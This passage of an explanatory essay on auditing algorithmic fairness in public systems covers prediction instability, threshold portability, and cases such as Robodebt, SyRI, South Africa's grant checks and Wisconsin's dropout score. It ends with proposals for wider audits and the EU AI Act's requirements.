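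With Meta's system on, advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less. The researchers' alternative, which splits the advertiser's budget between groups, reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Meta had voluntarily extended its system to job and credit advertisements, where it made little difference in a small test.

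The outside reviewer who checks Meta's compliance wouldn't see most of this, because the reviewer recalculates the variance from totals Meta supplies and gets no cost data. A public agency could make a similar mistake with a score used to offer help. If its target is an equal number of phone calls to each group, it can meet the target by calling the same few people repeatedly.

### When retraining changes the answer

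All the measures so far compare groups, but a model can also treat one person inconsistently. If engineers retrain it on a slightly different sample of past cases, it may flag someone the previous version would have cleared. This is called *prediction instability*, and it can be severe even when the groups' rates are equal.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured it on several datasets that fairness researchers often use. They set some people aside for testing and drew 101 new training samples from the rest, in the same way as the bootstrapping of the Swedish data. Then they trained a model on each sample and had all 101 models classify the same test cases. Their measure, *self-consistency*, is the chance that two of these models, picked at random, agree about a person:

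self-consistency = 1 − 2*ab* / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of models, *a* is the number that flag the person and *b* is the number that don't. With 101 models it works out like this:

| Models that flag the person | Models that don't | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 11 | 0.80 |
| 75 | 26 | 0.61 |
| 51 | 50 | 0.50 |

The prediction for the person in the last row is effectively a coin toss. When the researchers trained *random forests*, a method that combines many decision trees, on the court records from the COMPAS dispute, predictions for nearly a quarter of defendants were about this arbitrary. About half of defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. Self-consistency was almost the same for both racial groups, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the instability.

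The researchers then combined the models' predictions by vote, and made no prediction for anyone with a self-consistency below 0.75. This meant at least 87 of the 101 models had to agree. Among the people who received a prediction, error rates were close to equal between groups in almost every dataset, without any special fairness method.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that much of the unfairness reported on these datasets comes from testing only one model or a few. Individual models had very different error rates for each group, but the differences largely averaged out across models. With logistic regression on the court records, the average gap in false positive rates was only 2.1 percentage points before they left out the unstable predictions, and 1.8 or 3.0 points afterwards, depending on the version of the method. So in this case the small gap came mainly from averaging over many models,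 rather than from leaving out those predictions.

This doesn't refute the disparity ProPublica found in COMPAS scores, because the researchers trained new models on the court records and didn't test the commercial score that judges saw. A stable prediction can also be wrong. If caseworkers have recorded too many mistakes for migrants, all 101 models may learn to wrongly flag the same migrants, and those predictions would have perfect self-consistency.

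Setting people aside also means that someone else has to decide about them. With random forests on the court records, the method would set aside almost half of the defendants. In a dataset on incomes, one of two exceptions to the general finding, it set aside more men than women, and the gap in false negative rates fell only from 6.3 to 4.1 points. The models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the people set aside, compared with 17% overall, so leaving them out makes the remaining predictions look better. An audit of the whole system has to include what happens to these people next.

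Flagging groups at equal rates doesn't make a system fair if its flags are unstable. Suppose engineers train a model twice, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Each version flags 100 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men, but only 60 people in each group are flagged by both. Both versions pass every test of equal selection rates, yet whichever one is used, 40 of the 100 people under investigation in each group would not have been flagged with the other seed.

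Random checks also depend on luck, but the agency openly gives everyone a known chance of being picked and doesn't suggest that those picked did anything suspicious. When an unstable model flags someone, the agency treats the same kind of luck as evidence about that person. An agency can reduce the problem by averaging the predictions of many models, and it can choose not to flag people whose predictions still differ between models.

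### Same model, different computer

Results can differ even if nobody retrains the model. Computers round numbers as they multiply and add them, and the rounding depends on the chip and the software. With a threshold of 0.25, someone who scores 0.2500001 on one machine and 0.2499999 on another is flagged only on the first.

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the models, records and thresholds fixed and changed only these settings. They used public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. A common setting that rounds more coarsely to save time changed 41 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions on one chip and 39 on another, and the people affected were not all the same. None of the planned audit verdicts changed. No decisions changed under settings of this kind for logistic regression, the method behind Ana's score, or for decision trees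 like Rotterdam's.

Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had larger effects. A bigger language model that predicted whether people were employed selected 45% of them before compression and 54% after. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so the model passed an audit with a limit of five points. But when Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the compressed one had a gap of 5.4 points and failed. It had passed mainly because it selected more people, so the pass is not evidence that compression made the model fairer.

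The original verdict was uncertain anyway, because the 95% interval for the first gap, 4.3 to 7.0 points, included the limit. The same was true of every pass-or-fail verdict that changed at the thresholds fixed in advance, and no verdict under the four-fifths rule changed. For a typical benefits model, chance variation in the sample is therefore a much bigger concern than the choice of computer, though an agency that scores people with a compressed language model should audit the compressed version.

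### A limit borrowed from another city

A pass mark that works in one place can fail in another. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) studies audits that compare similar people living in different areas. Its measure counts the pairs in which the person from the area with more members of a protected group gets the worse outcome. Pairs get more weight when the two people are closely matched and their areas differ more.

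Even a fair system will, by chance, produce some pairs of similar people in which the person from the area with more minority residents is refused a benefit and the other is accepted. In a city where both people in each pair have a 20% chance of refusal, this happens in 16% of pairs (0.20 × 0.80). In a city where both have a 5% chance, it happens in 4.75% of pairs. An audit that allowed at most 10% would fail a fair system in the first city and might pass an unfair one in the second. Where people live and how closely they can be matched also affect the percentage.

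The researchers simulated cities of 800 residents, so they knew which systems were fair. They wanted an audit that failed 5% of fair systems, but with a limit taken from another population, it failed up to 21.0%. They then had the auditor build a separate benchmark for each city. The auditor modelled what fair decisions there would look like, generated many sets of them, and checked how often their score was at least as high as the audited system's. This brought the error rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%.

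Someone first has to decide how much refusals can cluster by district in a fair city. They may cluster in a district because a factory closed there, which the regulator may consider a legitimate reason for a difference. An audit that allowed for no such clustering judged 15.9% of fair systems unfair, but one that allows for too much will miss real discrimination. Jafta and colleagues argue that the data can't determine how much to allow, and that the regulator should decide before seeing the outcomes, because a later choice could produce almost any verdict.

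The paper's method is better at passing fair systems than at catching unfair ones. In the main test, it detected 22.4% of the unfair systems, while a borrowed limit detected 27.4%. An agency that passes an audit with so few people has therefore learned little about whether its system is fair.

### What a disparity audit should report

An audit report should let a reader recalculate the verdict and see how easily it could have been different. It should give:

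- The number of people in each group, how many the system flagged and, where random checks allow an estimate, how many it flagged wrongly, rather than ratios alone.
- How many people have no recorded group, and the range of results their answers could have produced.
- The pass mark, who chose it and why, with evidence that they chose it before seeing the results. The report should also say how large a disparity could still pass.
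- A 95% interval for each gap, and the number of comparisons the auditor made.
- The share of each group whose flag changes when engineers retrain the model on resampled data.
- The version of the model, the threshold, the dates and source of the data, and the computer settings if they differ from those in live use.
- The same group figures for the caseworkers or the older process that the model would replace.

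The auditor can then give a third verdict, "unsettled", besides pass and fail. In the Swedish data, the ratio for women and men stays below 0.80 even after allowing for sampling uncertainty, so the model clearly fails the four-fifths rule. The gap between women and men in Amsterdam's pilot could be due to chance, so that result is unsettled, and the city would need to check more cases before claiming a pass.

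## Injustice that group comparisons do not detect

Suppose Amsterdam had continued its pilot long enough to get reliable results, and had found that the algorithm wrongly flagged every group at the same rate. The city's Participation Council would still have had its original complaint, that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Equal error rates don't answer this complaint, because it concerns what the city may do to any applicant.

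### COMPAS without the racial gap

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if reporters had found no racial disparity in its scores. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks the field focuses on too narrow a question.

In a hypothetical case, two groups each have 1,000 defendants, 400 of whom would reoffend if released. A court detains the 200 people with the highest scores in each group, 120 of whom would have reoffended. Selection rates, precision and both error rates are the same for the two groups. But in each group, 80 of the people detained would not have reoffended, and the other 120 are detained for crimes they have not yet committed.

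Narayanan lists several objections that would apply even then. Detaining people because of a prediction may fail to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants can't easily challenge a score they don't understand. Jailing many people from one community also harms others who live there, and a risk score may delay deeper reform of the courts. He claims only that the debate about disparities has drawn attention away from these objections, not that they are decisive.

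Another objection is that a risk score judges people by what others did. Ana's score was high partly because past applicants with new bank accounts had made mistakes. Judging people this way can't always be wrong, since a caseworker's experience also comes from other people's files. The more important questions are what the state does with the prediction and whether the person can contest it. Ana can show her lease and bank statements, but a defendant can't prove that they won't commit a crime next year.

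Whether a decision is just also depends on how much harm it does. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded from the answers that no existing risk score can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. Hypothetical choices are fairly weak evidence, and Narayanan accepts that other methods might give different results. But if the conclusion is right, equalising error rates between groups would not make detention based on these scores acceptable.

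### Robodebt: debts without evidence

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people through a fixed rule rather than a learned model. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency could demand money back unless the person proved their actual earnings, sometimes from years earlier.

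Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The rule spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and hidden A$13,000. Averaging works only for people with steady incomes, and many people who claim benefits for part of a year do so because their income has changed.

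In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that an averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. Some of the people it pursued may have owed money, but averaging couldn't show which ones. Debts based on averaging alone were therefore unlawful, whoever received them.

Comparing women with men, or migrants with non-migrants, might have shown similar rates of false debts. Comparing people who had steady earnings with people who had irregular earnings would have exposed the fault quickly, but audits that cover only protected characteristics don't make this comparison. The rule would also have passed a test of prediction instability, because it gave the same wrong answer every time.

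In June 2026 a court approved the robodebt settlement, the largest class action settlement in Australia's history. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that a planned law would exempt about 125,000 people's compensation from tax and income tests.

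### SyRI: a secret model

The Dutch SyRI system combined personal data from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court in The Hague struck down the law behind it in February 2020 without having any measurement of disparities between groups. Outsiders couldn't have measured them because the state had kept the model and its risk indicators secret.

The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But it found that the law didn't strike a fair balance between this aim and people's privacy, partly because nobody could check how the system worked. The authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk of bias against poorer people and migrants. It treated this risk as another reason the secrecy was unacceptable, and didn't need to establish that discrimination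 had occurred.

A rule that allowed only measured disparities as evidence would have favoured the state here, because its own secrecy prevented the measurement.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa ruled against the automated checks on the Social Relief of Distress grant for several reasons. The grant pays R370 a month to working-age adults with incomes of R624 a month or less. People had to apply online, and the social security agency then checked government databases and asked banks how much money each applicant had received.

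These were the main problems he found:

- **Outdated records.** Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them after their circumstances had changed.
- **A wrong measure of income.** The bank check counted any deposit. If a neighbour without an account had R700 in wages paid into an applicant's account, the applicant would lose the grant. Twala ruled that "income" means regular earnings from work or investments.
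- **No other way to apply.** Many people poor enough to qualify had no smartphone or internet access.
- **Appeals without new evidence.** An applicant who appealed couldn't submit anything that the agency hadn't already received with the application. The government conceded that this was too narrow.
- **An improper purpose.** The state may use safeguards to prevent fraud, but Twala found that it was using these ones to keep eligible people out and save money. It estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit, but budgeted for only 10.5 million.

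The finding about purpose is the most open to dispute, and the other findings don't depend on motive. The Treasury said the checks were meant to prevent fraud and waste. Twala inferred another motive, partly because the government kept using methods it knew were inaccurate.

Twala relied on the right to equality, but he compared the rules for different grants, not error rates by sex or race. Applicants for other grants could apply in person. Equal error rates within this grant would not have resolved any of his objections.

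The challengers cited a 2021 estimate that outdated employment data would wrongly exclude 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. At the current grant of R370 a month, they would miss out on about R1.7 billion a month in total. An agency that looked only at its spending would count this as a saving. People who never applied because they had no phone wouldn't appear in its error rates.

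The government's appeal came before the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the government's lawyer said the system had about 15 million people in it and that replacing automated processing with human staff would cause "administrative paralysis". The lawyer admitted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected.

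Appeals may have offered little protection. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the challengers' claims that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals were rejected. Most of the rejected appeals could have been unfounded, but a tribunal that sees only the original information will usually reach the same decision. If half of all wrongly refused people appealed and 1% of them succeeded, only five in every 1,000 wrongly refused people would get their grant.

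Twala struck down both the database checks and the bank checks, which would leave the agency with applicants' own declarations and a questionnaire. The appeal judges asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" couldn't get help at the agency's offices. That help would solve the problem of access, but the agency would still need a reliable way to verify incomes.

The court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is waiting for the judgment before it finalises a permanent replacement. The Treasury also argues that the High Court interfered with decisions about public spending. If the government wins on that ground, the ruling won't show that the checks are accurate.

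### Wisconsin's dropout score

A score can also be accurate without doing much good. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scored every public middle school student in the state so that schools could help those least likely to graduate. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues followed about 215,000 of these students and found that the score sorted them fairly well (*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, 2023). Nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

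Finding out whether the label helped anyone was harder, because high-risk students differ from other students in many ways. The researchers therefore compared students who scored just above and just below the threshold for the high-risk label. These students were almost alike, so any jump in graduation rates at the threshold was probably due to the label and the help that came with it.

The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The label might have helped a lot or not at all. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about ten points or larger. The estimate also provides little evidence about the label's effect on students far below the threshold, who might have needed help most.

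Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts, and among students at the same school, race, sex and test scores were only weakly related to graduation. The researchers calculated that choosing students for help by school and district data alone would have raised graduation rates at least as much as the individual scores did, and at lower cost. This assumes that the available help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. The result also depends on how segregated the state's schools are, and the researchers warn against applying it to places such as New York City.

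Group comparisons did find a racial disparity. Among students whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80%, the scores averaged about 35% for White students and about 60% for non-White students. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached the White students first. Correcting the disparity would have moved non-White students up the list, but the value of the help they would have received is unknown. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state used the system from 2012 to 2023 and never systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores.

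The label may also have done harm. Kennise Perry, a former student who thinks her schools probably considered her high-risk, said of the system, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them" (The Markup, *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is. The Wisconsin results don't support such a general conclusion, since a gain of several points in graduation could be worth some stigma. But the state can't use the label's benefits to justify it if it doesn't know what those benefits are.

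### When groups should get different amounts of help

Selection rates can differ between groups even when a programme is fair. In 2019–20, more than 94% of White students in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. Black students were more than four times as likely not to graduate on time. If a programme could select exactly the students who needed help to graduate on time, the selection rate for White students would be about 0.24 times the rate for Black students, far below the four-fifths mark. To equalise the rates, the programme would have to turn away Black students who needed help or give places to White students who didn't.

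The same applies to the American health score, where selecting more Black patients was an improvement because they were sicker than other patients with the same score. In both cases, an auditor should compare people with similar needs and check whether they are equally likely to get help.

This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to fraud checks, because a group that makes more mistakes doesn't benefit from being investigated more. An agency could also call any gap a difference in need, so it should have to support that claim with evidence other than its own scores.

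### Reasons to keep comparing groups

Disparities between groups can still be evidence of other wrongs. In Sweden, for example, the reporters' findings helped prompt the data protection inquiry, which examined more than whether rates were equal across groups. Narayanan and his co-authors describe measures of disparity as diagnostics that can reveal a discriminatory system, but say that nobody should treat them as conditions for a system to satisfy.

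Comparing outcomes between groups can fail to detect injustice. A large gap gives an auditor a reason to look further, but the absence of a gap is not evidence that the debts a scoring system identifies are real or that appeals work.

*Discrimination law can also give people a remedy.* Narayanan notes that companies have a strong incentive to avoid liability. He cites Amazon, which abandoned a tool for screening job applications after finding gender bias, and a British police force that changed a risk score over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. He thinks such successes are rare, and that companies and agencies fix disparities more readily than they provide proper appeals, because appeals require staff.

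The alternatives to discrimination law also vary by country. The South African challengers could rely on a constitutional right to social assistance, which many constitutions lack. Where no such right exists, evidence of a disparity may be a claimant's best route to court. But a legal right helps only if someone enforces it, as the uninvestigated complaints in Sweden show.

*Human decisions may be worse.* Narayanan quotes a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and others that simulated replacing bail judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. The algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while narrowing racial disparities. In Amsterdam, the caseworkers who took over again from the model had shown their own biases.

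This is a good argument against assuming that removing a model removes the injustice, but a weaker one for keeping the model, because it compares only two ways of doing the same thing. If detaining people based on risk is wrong, choosing more accurately whom to detain will reduce the number of wrongs but won't justify the rest. The comparison also leaves out other options, such as detaining far fewer people or continuing to pay benefits during a check.

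Critics sometimes claim that fixing disparities makes an unjust system last longer. Narayanan thinks this is hard to test, but he gives an example of how it could happen. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether it predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one product that scored video interviews found that adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score. A tool like this could treat every group equally because its scores are unrelated to how well anyone would do the job.

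### What a wider audit would examine

Ragnedda and Ruiu propose adding a "power test" to existing audits. Auditors would ask four questions:

1. Who defined the problem, and which alternatives did they consider?
2. Who controls the data, the model and the contract?
3. Who benefits, and who bears the errors?
4. Who can contest a decision?

The first question matters because scoring systems can reshape how officials define social problems and who deserves support, according to a study of Peru's system for assessing household poverty, summarised in LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*. The second question matters when an agency buys its model. Ragnedda and Ruiu want contracts to guarantee access to documentation and independent testing, and to let the agency change supplier without losing essential data.

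The EU's AI Act already requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which public bodies must carry out before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. It covers some of the same ground:

| What an audit should examine | Power test | EU assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Who chose the objective and why | How the agency will use the system, with no need to justify the objective |
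| **Validity** | Left to the technical audit | Left to the Act's separate rules on accuracy |
| **Cost of errors** | Includes delays, paperwork and the cost of appealing | Risks of harm to the people affected |
| **Appeals** | Whether people can challenge the data, reach a responsible official and get a timely remedy | What the agency will do if harm occurs, including how it handles complaints |
| **Using no model** | What would happen without automation | Not required |

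The power test is more demanding than the EU assessment, particularly on purpose and alternatives. It would also have affected people help set a system's objectives, whereas the EU only encourages agencies to involve them "where appropriate". But the power test is a proposal in an opinion article, while the assessment is law. Neither fully covers the Wisconsin problem, because a technical audit can confirm that a score predicts dropout without testing whether acting on the score helps students.

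The Act's high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The developer has to manage risks, check the quality of the data and document the system. The agency has to tell people that it is using the system and assign competent staff to oversee it. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

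These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but were postponed to December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use may have longer, since the Act as passed in 2024 gave them until August 2030. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest using the delay to improve the assessment, for example by adding questions about alternatives to AI.

Another gap in the Act is that its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A scheme like Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside it, and so might South Africa's database and bank checks. An agency that wants to prevent similar failures should audit any automated decision that can take away someone's income, whether or not the software learned from data.

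### Who decides whether to use a model

A common objection to wider audits is that auditors would end up making policy. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that auditors show who chose a system's objective and leave elected politicians, regulators and courts to decide whether the choice was acceptable.

But asking officials to state their objectives may not reveal much. Narayanan draws on a 1959 article by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators usually find out what they value by choosing between specific policies, rather than agreeing on values first and then looking for a policy to match. If an auditor asks why an agency chose a target, the agency may therefore give a neat reason that nobody had in mind at the time.

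An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the practical options. Suppose a city has €300,000 to help tenants facing eviction, and each place on its programme costs €1,000. Of the 1,000 tenants at risk, 200 will lose their homes without help. A model would cost €100,000, while the other two methods cost almost nothing:

| How the city chooses | Places it can afford | Share of places that go to tenants in need | Tenants in need reached |
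|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| **Simple rule based on rent arrears** | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| **Lottery** | 300 | 20% | 60 |

The model reaches the most tenants in need, though only ten more than the simple rule. If the budget were €200,000, the model would reach 50 of them and the rule 60, because paying for the model would use half the money. Narayanan cites work by Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by helping more people than by predicting more accurately who needs help.

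The table doesn't determine which option is fairest. Some people might prefer the rule because tenants can understand it and dispute a mistake about their arrears. Others might accept a less transparent method if it saves ten more homes. The auditor's task is to get the numbers right and make sure the table includes the options without a model when the city council votes.
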